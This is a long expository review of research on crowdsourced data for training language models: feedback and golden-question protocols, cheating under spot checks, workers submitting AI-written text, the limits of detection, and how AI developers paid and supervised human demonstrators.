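Researchers who test language models need people to write questions that are hard for a model but have clear answers. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?*, randomly assigned workers to write multiple-choice questions under one of four procedures. The first was a baseline. In the second, workers also had to justify their answers, which did not by itself make the questions harder.

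The other two procedures trained the workers, assessed their questions in rounds, sent them feedback and kept only those who did well. This worked when experts assessed the questions. On questions where human readers all agreed on the answer, the gap between human and model accuracy was on average twice as large as for the baseline questions. The procedure didn't prove effective when other crowd workers assessed the questions.

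This result is directly relevant to staged review in which the first reviewer comes from the same pool as the writer. It suggests that the usefulness of feedback depends on how well the reviewer can judge the work, at least for a subtle quality such as difficulty. However, the successful procedure combined training, feedback and selection, so the experiment can't show whether the same people wrote better or the weaker writers were removed.

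In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had workers read a sentence and write others that had to be true, might be true or had to be false if the first one was true. Workers tend to fall into habits on this task, such as adding "not" to make a sentence false, and a model can learn the habit instead of the meaning. In one group, linguists examined each round of data for gaps and habits and gave workers new constraints for the next round. Another group could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

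The linguists' involvement made the examples more reliably difficult without lowering their quality, and the chatroom had no measurable effect. Experiments on review rarely go on to train a model on the data, but this one did, and models trained on the more difficult data did no better on other datasets. The models were learning to classify sentences, so the result may not hold for models that learn to write from demonstrations. Still, it means a vendor can't assume that better-looking examples will produce a better model.

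An expert who reads a whole batch can also see defects that a reviewer of single answers would miss. If thirty accountants all open with the same paragraph on the advantages of leasing, each answer may pass review on its own, and only someone who compares them will see that they share a template.

### Golden answers that workers can see

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) studied tasks where some items take far more work than others. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. The researchers scored the overlap between each worker's boxes and the correct ones from 0 to 100, with 0 for a missed face. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces rose, although workers earned more for the crowded photographs.

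Demonstrations vary in the same way. A prompt about one tax rule may need a single lookup, while the baker's question needs half a dozen, and nobody knows how many until someone has done the work. The researchers tried several standard remedies and then developed the only one that helped:

| Design | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline: one fee for up to seven faces, a higher one for eight or more | 73.7 |
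| Fee proportional to the exact number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low base fee plus a bonus for each face marked correctly | 59.5 |
| Small tasks of up to three faces, which other workers had located | 71.7 |
| Small tasks of up to three faces, located from the known answers | 67.5 |
| Several workers in turn, each adding to or correcting the last one's boxes | 55.6 |
| Visible golden questions | 75.5 |
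| Visible golden questions, improved version | 79.3 |

The bonus may have failed because workers didn't want to do most of the work on a promise of later payment. In the typo experiments by Ho and colleagues, where a bonus did help, workers received it on top of the full base payment. Splitting the work into small tasks didn't help either, and it took more than three times as long.

The worst result came from the design most like staged review. Each worker in the sequence was paid 8 cents, whether they drew up to three new boxes, adjusted existing ones or declared the photograph finished. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers mistook the job for a simple check and declared photographs finished too early. The flat fee may also have encouraged this, since declaring a photograph finished paid as much as drawing three boxes. Paying reviewers by the item can have the same effect.

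Golden questions normally stay hidden, as in the Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues. In this study, workers couldn't recognise a golden question beforehand, but they saw the correct answer as soon as they submitted their own. The screen showed both sets of boxes, the number of faces missed, the number of boxes that matched no face, and the accuracy of each remaining box. In the standard version, about one photograph in five was golden, and workers with poor results got a warning that they might lose access to future tasks.

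Asking golden questions only at the start raised average accuracy as much as asking them at regular intervals, but quality then declined as workers went on. The researchers therefore tried placing them close together at first (at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) and later using about one in twenty. Quality held steady, but average accuracy was only 75.7. The improved version started from the same schedule and added consequences. Workers who failed a golden question got another immediately, and three failures in a row with a low average ended their participation. A banner showed each worker's current accuracy and whether it was high enough for a bonus. Most of the additional improvement came from the photographs with many faces.

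Visible golden questions probably worked partly as instructions. A worker who sees that a box should be tighter, or that a face in the background counts, learns something that a general rule may not convey. Selection also contributed, because the improved version removed persistent low scorers and some workers left after the first few checks. Workers could do as many photographs as they liked, so the experiment can't show how much each one improved. It also can't separate the effects of the banner, the bonus and the rules for workers who failed, because the improved version introduced them together. In an earlier comparison, a bonus for good results on golden questions did no better than a warning for bad ones.

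Applying this to demonstrations would be expensive. An accountant who writes 27 answers a week would meet seven golden prompts in the first week, and each would take about as long as an ordinary one. An expert would then have to compare the accountant's answers with the reference answers, whereas a program can measure the overlap of two boxes. A cheaper version would use short exercises, such as finding the error in a finished cost table, with immediate corrections. These could teach writers to remember the resale value, but would reveal little about their care on ordinary work, because the writers would know they were doing an exercise.

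### Who cheats when checks fall

The studies of feedback mostly concern people who want to do the task well, but spot checks are also meant to deter people who don't. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested this deterrent effect at a company that telephoned people to ask for donations to non-profit organisations. The study covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Callers earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges, so they could gain by reporting made-up pledges.

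The company rang back a sample of the supposed donors. It counted a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected or the person denied having pledged, and it deducted bad pledges from the caller's weekly incentive pay. A few suspicious pledges didn't lead to heavy discipline, but an unusually large number could lead to dismissal. Each check cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to know how few checks the company could make.

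In June 1994, the company began checking 25% of pledges at four of its 16 call centres but told callers and supervisors about only some of the results. This let the researchers measure cheating accurately while varying how much checking there appeared to be. At one centre, the apparent rate of checking started at zero, so callers there initially lost no pay for false pledges. Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment.

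Cheating rose when the checks seemed to stop. The centres averaged about 0.02 suspicious pledges for every verified one. An apparent checking rate of zero raised this ratio by about 0.03 the following week, while differences between higher rates had smaller effects. This suggests that introducing a little visible checking matters more than increasing it further, although the experiment lasted only 14 weeks.

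Some callers seem to have cheated more because they had got away with it. Each suspicious pledge that escaped a deduction in one week was associated with about 1.27 more from the same caller in the next. Habitual cheats could produce that pattern without responding to the checks, but this explanation is less likely because there was no such link for suspicious pledges that the company did report back, or for pledges from donors who had simply changed their minds.

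However, a substantial proportion of employees didn't respond to the change. Those who did tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment. The researchers surveyed these opinions just before the experiment, so people didn't make them up afterwards to excuse cheating more. But the opinions may not have caused the extra cheating. People who are inclined to cheat could also be inclined to think badly of their employers, in which case kinder management wouldn't make them cheat less.

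Nagin and colleagues did not find the largest increase among callers who could easily find equally good work elsewhere, though they had expected to because those callers had the least to lose. This counts somewhat against the earlier deterrence calculation, in which the value of future work was most of the penalty. But the company rarely imposed more than a deduction, so the threat of losing the job may have been too remote to matter. A vendor that removes writers after one bad answer would provide a stronger test.

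The checks at the call centres were also unusually conclusive, because one telephone call was generally enough to establish whether a donor had pledged. A vendor could make its own spot checks more conclusive by requiring a link to the source of each figure and opening a few of the links, which takes minutes.

The vendor would also have to tell the writers what it found. Callers at the centre with an apparent checking rate of zero faced more real checks than before, but they cheated more because they were told none of the results. The same could happen if a developer deletes bad demonstrations from a finished batch, or a reviewer corrects a guessed premium, and neither tells the writer. Reporting every rejection also has a drawback if reviewers are often wrong. Voters in the Soylent experiment rejected about one good suggestion in six, and writers who lose pay for sound work at that rate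 have reason to think the vendor unfair.

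## Measurements of AI-written text submitted as human work

At the call centres Nagin and colleagues studied, one telephone call could usually expose a made-up pledge. It is harder to prove that someone pasted AI text, and a piece rate makes pasting profitable. If the accountant takes ten minutes to paste a chatbot's answer to the baker's question and change a few words, the $60 fee works out at $360 an hour instead of $40. The answer will probably be fluent and tidy enough to pass a quick review.

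Deterring writers from pasting AI text takes a heavy penalty. Honest work would earn the accountant about $7 in those ten minutes, so pasting brings in an extra $53. If reviewers check one answer in twenty for AI text and recognise it half the time, the earlier spot-check formula implies that an accountant who gets caught would have to lose the fee and about $2,070 in future work for honest writing to pay as well as pasting. Hourly pay weakens the incentive to paste but doesn't remove it, because a writer can paste an answer and do something else for the rest of the recorded time.

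Fine-tuning on pasted chatbot answers teaches the developer's model another model's style and mistakes. Those mistakes are especially likely to recur across submissions. If two hundred accountants put similar questions to the same chatbot, many may submit the same wrong tax rule, and a developer who believes the answers are human has no reason to look for this. The developer may also unknowingly break OpenAI's terms, which, as The Decoder pointed out, forbid using its models' output to train competing products. It is less certain how much pasted text harms a finished model, because the studies below measured what people submitted, but none trained a chatbot on it.

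### The first estimates, from 2023

In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

"Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence" (2023) estimated how many of 46 summaries submitted by crowd workers were AI-generated. It used a classifier trained on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and 320 that ChatGPT wrote. This classifier labelled 99% of its test examples correctly, while GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The custom classifier gave 21 of the workers' summaries (46%) more than a 50% probability of being AI-generated, and 15 (33%) more than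 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% reflects only the choice of cut-off. With sampling error included, the 95% confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that five workers wrote their summaries without pasting. The classifier labelled all five as human. This is only weak evidence that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI text, because five correct results are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

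In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to prevent AI use. They first gave the same task to Prolific workers with no instructions about AI, and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-generated. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions. Some workers were asked directly not to use AI, others got a hint to use their own words, and the rest got neither. Some saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy its text, and others couldn't copy or paste at all. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use.

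| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered AI use by 5.8 percentage points, the image by 7.6 and disabling pasting by 7.0. The hint lowered it by 1.9 points, which could be chance. Each cell has about 80 workers and a margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 points, so small differences between cells are unreliable.

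*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* measured a summary's quality by the share of the abstract's important keywords it kept. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI kept 40.1%, compared with 31.2% for the others, but they were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1%. In the paper's 2025 version, asking workers directly not to use AI reduced keyword retention by 5.8%, perhaps because they became reluctant to reuse the abstract's wording. The obstacles to copying had no clear effect on quality.

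### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most newer estimates are lower, even though chatbots have become much better and more popular since then. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. By these criteria, 8% of 50 Prolific participants used AI, compared with 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating did not guarantee human work. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have worked together.

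*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for Prolific. About 9% of the 928 participants in its three studies submitted text they hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this.

Software that completes a whole survey by itself seems rarer. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), one study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. The flagged answers were so inconsistent that they probably came from older kinds of scripts rather than chatbots.

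The newest and most direct estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), for which 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories and work records. The researchers matched the two by time and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. By this measure, ChatGPT contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1%), and the rate did not detectably increase over more than three years. About 68% of the workers had submitted such an answer at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

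This 1% is probably too low for demonstrations. Most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. Many Prolific tasks require little or no writing, so the rate among writing tasks could be much higher. It can't be calculated, because the researchers recorded the type of answer only where ChatGPT was used. AI use was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and demonstrations are usually both. But the one-third estimate from 2023 comes from a task chosen because it suits AI, and a vendor with better supervision could have a much lower rate. Leaked vendor files do contain AI-generated submissions, so the problem also occurs in demonstration work.

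Workers faced almost no penalty for using AI, since they were paid for 99.6% of their AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for their other submissions. They were also paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the researcher made a payment decision. The chance of getting caught, a term in the spot-check formula, was close to zero.

Without the 21 heaviest users of AI, the rate of AI-written text would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%, so vendors could remove much of the problem by checking some answers from every writer.

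### How incentives change the use of an assistant

Writers can also use AI for only part of a text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether the terms of a bonus affect how much of the AI's text people keep. In one experiment, 200 people each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the people in each experiment had an AI assistant, which they had to consult at least once.

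The researchers also randomly varied the bonus. Some participants competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original work. The others could all earn a bonus by meeting a quality standard. The standard covered organisation and technique for stories, and information and communication for pitches.

Among participants with access to the assistant, 91% of those writing stories and 83% of those writing pitches asked it for at least one complete draft. The originality bonus led participants to keep less of the assistant's text. Jo and Raghavan measured the share of short word sequences in each final text that came from the assistant and not from the participant's own prompts. For pitches, the median was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus.

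The originality bonus also made AI-assisted pitches less alike on six of seven measures of similarity in meaning and style. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but the change was not statistically significant. Story writers with this bonus spent up to 50% longer composing prompts, but this added little variety. Most of the variety seems to have come from people's own editing. AI-assisted work was still generally more uniform than unaided work. Texts written for the originality bonus also scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

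The usual bonus for a good review score resembles the one in the quality condition, where people kept most of the AI's text. However, every participant could earn a bonus, so the experiments don't show whether a quality bonus leads to more AI text than a flat fee. The two conditions also differed in both competition and what they rewarded. Rewarding originality is risky when accountants write the answers, because their answers about tax should agree. A vendor could reward originality in wording and examples, but not in facts.

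Writers with the assistant took an average of 18.6 minutes per story, only two minutes less than those without it. But both groups were trying to earn a bonus and couldn't paste text from outside the task. A writer who only wants to get past a reviewer could finish much faster.

### What detection can establish

A text detector estimates how closely a passage resembles known AI writing, but it can't establish who wrote it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that detectors become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or the subject is unfamiliar, and that text written by a person and an AI together is even harder to detect.

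Even a fairly good detector can flag many honest writers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 demonstrations contain pasted AI text, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 40 demonstrations with pasted text and about 48 without, so more than half of its flags would be false. If the errors were independent, an honest accountant who writes 27 answers a week would have a 75% chance of at least one false flag each week. In practice, the errors might fall mostly on writers whose natural style is formal and polished, so several flags against one person are weaker evidence than they seem.

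Human readers have similar problems. In Xu and Malkin's survey, two raters suspected 6 participants who had not been flagged for AI use from copy-paste logs and self-reports, and accepted 11 who had. Some people detect AI text much better than others. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that editors and writers who often use chatbots were accurate, but it selected them partly for their performance, so a vendor would have to test its reviewers before relying on them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes an internal guide for reviewers on OpenAI projects that calls detection tools unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern.

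Keystroke records can establish that someone didn't type an answer into the box, but not whether the text came from a chatbot, a colleague or the writer's own notes. A writer who retypes a chatbot's answer can pass this check. Copy-paste logs record that someone copied or pasted text, and sometimes the text itself. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, though the researchers suspected only 23% of using AI.

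Other signals of AI use are weaker. Xu and Malkin tried flagging anyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open questions. This rule agreed with their main method for 79.9% of participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. Completion speed is no more reliable. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI text in their data cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

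Monitoring whether writers leave the page or paste text could penalize good demonstrations. An accountant who looks up a van's insurance premium has to leave the page and may paste in the figure and its source, while one who guesses the premium would not look suspicious. Prolific warns researchers that typing-speed and screen-focus checks wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use was at least 27.5%, compared with 84% without the block, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another approach is to ask an accountant suspected of using AI where a figure came from or why the answer recommends buying. This tests whether the accountant understands the answer, which matters more to the developer than who typed it. A fair process would also let the accountant show notes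 or drafts before losing pay.

### When a developer still wants human text

AI-assisted answers can be better than unaided ones. The AI-assisted summaries kept more keywords, and the participants flagged by Asher and colleagues outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant ahead of about 93% of the group. In a survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the most common reason for using AI was needing help to express one's thoughts. An accountant who does the research and has a chatbot tidy the prose may give a better answer than one who writes every word.

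A developer that only wants good text could therefore allow AI, as long as the accountant contributes to the draft, for example by checking a premium or correcting a tax rule. If a vendor supplied the AI draft openly and recorded the changes, the developer could see what it was paying for. The vendor would then face the difficulty Yin and colleagues described, that it becomes harder to motivate people to check drafts as errors become rarer.

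Human text is most valuable where current models fail. If chatbots tend to leave out the van's resale value, a developer might commission demonstrations to correct that error, and an accountant who pastes in a chatbot's answer would reintroduce it. Developers also need unaided writing when they want the variety of styles and judgements found among people, or a human standard to compare a model against, and even an excellent AI answer would provide neither.

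## How developers paid, timed and supervised their own demonstrators

Developers that want people to research their answers have to set terms of work that encourage it, and several have published the terms they used. These accounts describe people who wrote or judged text for real training projects, whereas the experiments on pay mostly studied short tasks such as finding typos. But the developers rarely varied the terms to see what would change, so their accounts are better evidence of which arrangements are workable than of which are best.

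### From outsourced checks to close supervision

OpenAI at first left most quality control to a vendor. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had Scale AI collect human judgements of model-written text. Scale changed its usual quality systems to cope with subjective tasks and deliver results very quickly. Workers picked the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Actual agreement was 38% on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. The resulting model wrote summaries that the workers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

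Stiennon and colleagues supervised people much more closely in their summarisation project. They hired workers through two vendors and Upwork, a freelancing site, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many pairs of summaries they compared. During paid training, new workers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept workers who agreed with them often enough and reached a minimum speed, so people paid by the hour still couldn't take as long as they liked.

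After training, 10–20% of each worker's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare workers. The researchers answered workers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements in video calls. They fired the lowest performers. Before reading a Reddit post, workers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguities are harder to notice once you know what the author intended.

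On one set of comparisons, workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. When researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can therefore help people apply the same standard, although it can also lead them to share a mistake. Removing data from workers who agreed less with others did not improve the model trained on the judgements. The researchers had already dismissed the weakest workers by then, so selection may still have helped.

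These workers only judged summaries; the Reddit posters wrote the demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues considered spending a similar amount of labour on high-quality demonstrations, to compare the two ways of using people's time, but decided it would cost too much.

OpenAI's InstructGPT team used a similar arrangement for people who did write demonstrations. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote responses to delicate prompts. The researchers scored these responses from 1 to 7. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average writing score of 6. Successful candidates then got training, detailed instructions and a shared chat room.

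The team also hired contractors who had not taken the screening test, and used them only for evaluation. These contractors agreed with each other on 77.3% of rankings, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The test therefore doesn't seem to have selected people who ranked more consistently, but it may still have selected better writers.

The instructions may have mattered too. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, but the team reversed that order for the final evaluations. An accountant who followed the first rule in good faith might guess the van's insurance premium to give the baker a complete table, and a reviewer could easily mistake the guess for a shortcut.

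### Paying for research by the hour

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. They collected about 6,200 demonstrations, mostly answering questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors searched the web, opened pages, quoted useful passages and wrote an answer that cited them. The system recorded these steps, and the model learned to imitate the research as well as the answer.

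The contractors earned an hourly rate regardless of how many tasks they completed. Each candidate first did a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average.

Recording demonstrators' research makes it much easier to detect a common shortcut, guessing a fact instead of looking it up. If an accountant guesses a baker's insurance premium, the recording will contain no search for it.

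The citations also made review easier. Other contractors compared pairs of model answers, which took about ten minutes per pair. They judged whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source. Nakano and colleagues did not ask them to research every claim independently, because that would have been difficult and subjective. A vendor could review demonstrations the same way, but a reviewer who sees only the quoted passages may miss an important fact that the writer left out.

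Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of all the data, demonstrations and comparisons combined. At the average times per task, that is over 500 hours of work each. People who do that much work get a lot of practice, and researchers can get to know them. But one contractor's habit, such as always opening with a definition, could appear in about a tenth of the data.

Nakano and colleagues also asked contractors what shortcuts, if any, they had found for doing the task more quickly. The question was part of a survey of everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, which the researchers ran once for demonstrations and twice for comparisons. Most respondents enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but a significant minority found the tasks repetitive.

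The paper reports these ratings but not the answers about shortcuts. Those answers would probably have been incomplete, since contractors have little reason to tell an employer about a shortcut that breaks the rules. The survey also left out people who quit early. Still, asking about shortcuts could show which steps people find tedious, and it takes almost no effort.

The paper does describe one possible shortcut, in which contractors comparing answers could flag a question as nonsensical or unsuitable and skip the rest of the task. Towards the end of the project, the researchers removed this option because they thought contractors were overusing it. Skipping earns no extra money under hourly pay, but it lets someone avoid a difficult or boring comparison.

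### When most of the work is reading

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that contractors took an average of over 12 hours to read a whole book and a little over an hour to summarise it. More than nine tenths of the time went on reading, which can't be observed directly in the finished summary. A fixed fee per book would give contractors a strong reason to skim.

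Wu and colleagues paid contractors by the hour and divided the task so that nobody had to read a whole book. Contractors summarised passages of about 600 tokens, and later summarised groups of those summaries. A passage took about 2.5 minutes to read and four minutes to summarise. The researchers estimate that the labour needed for 100,000 of these short tasks would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

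Dividing the work made later tasks depend on earlier ones. When lower-level summaries were less coherent, contractors agreed less about which higher-level summary was better. Similarly, in the Soylent experiments, two workers' edits to the same sentence didn't fit together.

A second contractor often gave detailed feedback on a summary, and the writer could respond. This could protect good work from mistaken corrections, a risk many review systems don't address. If a reviewer wrongly changes the tax treatment of the baker's lease, for example, the accountant can point to the rule. Replying takes extra time, but writers on hourly pay are paid for it.

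The researchers also tried to save reading time by having contractors write several summaries of the same passage at different lengths, but the summaries were too similar to be worth collecting. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) had more success in *SQuALITY* by having writers read a science-fiction story of 3,000 to 6,000 words and answer five questions about it, each in 75 to 500 words. Reading took 20 to 40 minutes and the whole task 40 to 120.

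Four writers answered the same questions about each story and then reviewed one another's answers. They marked typos and factual errors, ranked the other three answers to each question and explained how each could be better. Writers received the comments before their next batch of work. Reviewers had already read the story and thought about the questions, so they could check 15 answers in 20 to 30 minutes.

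This arrangement could partly solve the problem of cheap review for the baker's question. Four accountants who had each looked up an insurance premium would quickly notice if one of their figures was far too low. But the developer would have to buy four answers to every prompt, and might prefer to spend the money on answers to four different prompts.

Comparing these projects by number of demonstrations can be misleading, because some demonstrations take much more work than others. InstructGPT's contractors wrote most of the prompts for its demonstrations themselves, and the answers to those prompts averaged 38 tokens, or perhaps 30 words. Half were 18 tokens or shorter. A contractor could write dozens of such answers in the time that one SQuALITY story took. The researchers also built several training examples from some of the instructions, so the 13,000 training prompts did not have to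 be written one by one.

### Bonuses for beating other writers

Wang and colleagues paid their 11 Upwork writers $13 per story for writing and $8 for reviewing. For each question, the best answer earned a bonus of $2.50, and the others earned $1.25, $0.75 and $0.50 in order of rank. Reviewers earned a $0.50 bonus for each pair of answers they ranked in the same order as the combined ranking. Bonuses averaged $6.25 per story for writing and $5.57 for reviewing.

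With average bonuses, a writer who took 40 minutes per story earned about $29 an hour, and one who took two hours earned less than $10. Reviewing paid $27 to $41 an hour. A slow writer could improve their rank by being careful, but even first place on all five questions paid only $25.50 per story, or about $13 an hour for someone who took two hours. Some Upwork writers left the project, and some said other jobs on the site paid more.

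Paying by rank fixes the total cost in advance, and developers don't have to decide what score deserves a bonus. Its weakness is that the four writers share $5 per question, an average of $1.25 per answer, whether their answers are excellent or poor. A writer gains by being more careful than the other three, but the total bonus stays the same if all four hurry.

Writers also had to rank their competitors' answers. A second-best writer who unfairly put the best answer last could lose up to $1 in reviewing bonuses, but would gain $1.25 if this moved their own answer into first place. The risk of dishonest ranking was probably small, because three people ranked each answer and one dishonest ranking would often change nothing. The risk would be larger if the bonuses for writing were much bigger than those for accurate review.

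### Contests and volunteers

Developers have also obtained demonstrations without paying for each answer or hour. In 2023, the software company Databricks needed a dataset without ChatGPT text, to avoid restrictions on how it could use the data. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) quotes Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, describing a "gamified" process in which employees wrote examples and improved their colleagues' entries. Nearly 5,000 employees produced 15,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, or about three each, which the company used to train its Dolly model.

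Search Engine Journal describes the incentive as a contest and reports that Databricks told employees to choose only questions they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. That instruction lets people work on subjects they know, which is useful when a company can't match every prompt to an expert. Databricks also told them not to take information from any website except Wikipedia. This may have reduced copying, but it would have prevented an accountant from looking up a current insurance premium.

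Databricks later removed entries in which the answer was identical to the instruction. A simple program can find such entries, so their presence in the published data suggests that colleagues hadn't carefully checked everything. The entries could have come from careless contestants or from an error in the company's data processing.

OpenAssistant relied on over 13,500 volunteers worldwide, who wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of points and public leaderboards used instead of pay. Answering as the assistant earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more effort. Many points came only after other users had judged an answer. A high ranking added points, while a spam label or enough negative votes removed them.

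This is similar to performance-based payment, except that the reward is status. Both have the weakness that people can reward only the qualities they notice.

The project automatically deleted messages that several users flagged as spam, and human moderators reviewed other serious complaints. A "Trollboard" ranked users by the negative labels, reports and votes their messages had received, which helped a few moderators decide whose work to read first. Of the 74,781 messages in a sample, the project had deleted about 4.6%.

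Volunteers were much more willing to start conversations than to complete them. They wrote so many first prompts that the organisers used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. When the data was published, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery. Many users said answering as the assistant was the task they enjoyed most, but it took more thought and often some research. A project that doesn't pay its contributors therefore has less control over which work gets done.

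As in WebGPT, a small number of people contributed much of the data, but nobody tested these volunteers beforehand. Some may have used automated tools despite the project's efforts to prevent copying. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the views and interests of the most active users are probably overrepresented. For No Robots, Hugging Face took the more conventional approach of buying 10,000 demonstrations from skilled writers.

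### What developers disclose now

The OpenAI papers describe supervision in detail but give less detail about pay. Stiennon and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Nakano and colleagues all report paying by the hour but don't give the rate. Wang and colleagues list every fee and bonus, and their figures show that reviewing paid better than writing.

More recent documentation seems to contain less about the people who produce the data, judging by the limited detail that Chalkidis found. The comparison with the earlier papers isn't entirely fair, because those papers were about learning from people, so collecting human data was part of the research. Documentation for a commercial model has much more to cover, and the developer may not want competitors to copy its methods.

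Some information on pay and time in 2026 comes from sources other than the developers, such as advertised rates on AITraining.jobs and Dzieza's interviews with workers. These can show what a vendor offers and how long a task takes, but are less useful for learning how often developers reject work or whether better terms reduced errors.

The older arrangements may also be harder to apply to current work. In a three-hour trial, a WebGPT candidate could complete about 12 demonstrations, which gave the researchers a reasonable sample to check. A candidate for the Mercor project that Dzieza described might finish only one task in that time, so a developer would have to pay for a much longer trial or judge candidates on less evidence.

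### Why these projects can't isolate the effect of pay

The table compares the main terms and the problems that each project reported. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Project and task | Pay | Time | Checks | Reported problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries (2020): comparing two summaries | Hourly | – | Shared questions, feedback, dismissal of low performers | Agreement of only about 65% in the hardest cases |
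| Book summaries (2021): summarising passages | Hourly | About 6.5 minutes per passage | Feedback from a second contractor, with a chance to reply | Several summaries of one passage were too similar |
| WebGPT (2021): research and written answers | Hourly | About 15 minutes per answer | Paid trial, which researchers checked by hand | Five people supplied half the data |
| InstructGPT (2022): answers to varied prompts | Paid contractors | – | Screening test, training, chat room | Some contractors found the work repetitive |
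| SQuALITY (2022): five answers about a story | $13 plus bonuses, or $20 an hour | 40–120 minutes per story | Ranking and comments from other writers | Some writers quit |
| Dolly (2023): prompts and answers | Contest for employees | – | Edits by colleagues | Some answers repeated the prompt |
| OpenAssistant (2023): conversations | None, but points | – | Ratings by volunteers, moderators | Heavy contributors, possible automated entries |

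If experts found fewer false claims in WebGPT's answers than in Dolly's, hourly pay might be the reason, but so might the paid trial, the contractors' education or the requirement to cite sources. The questions also differed, and Dolly's writers could use only one website. There are too few projects, with too many differences between them, for any statistical adjustment to separate the effects of these factors.

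The projects also measured quality differently. WebGPT's researchers asked people which of two answers they preferred, while OpenAssistant's volunteers rated messages on several scales. In SQuALITY, first place means only that an answer was better than three others about the same story. None of these results can be converted into an error rate comparable across projects.

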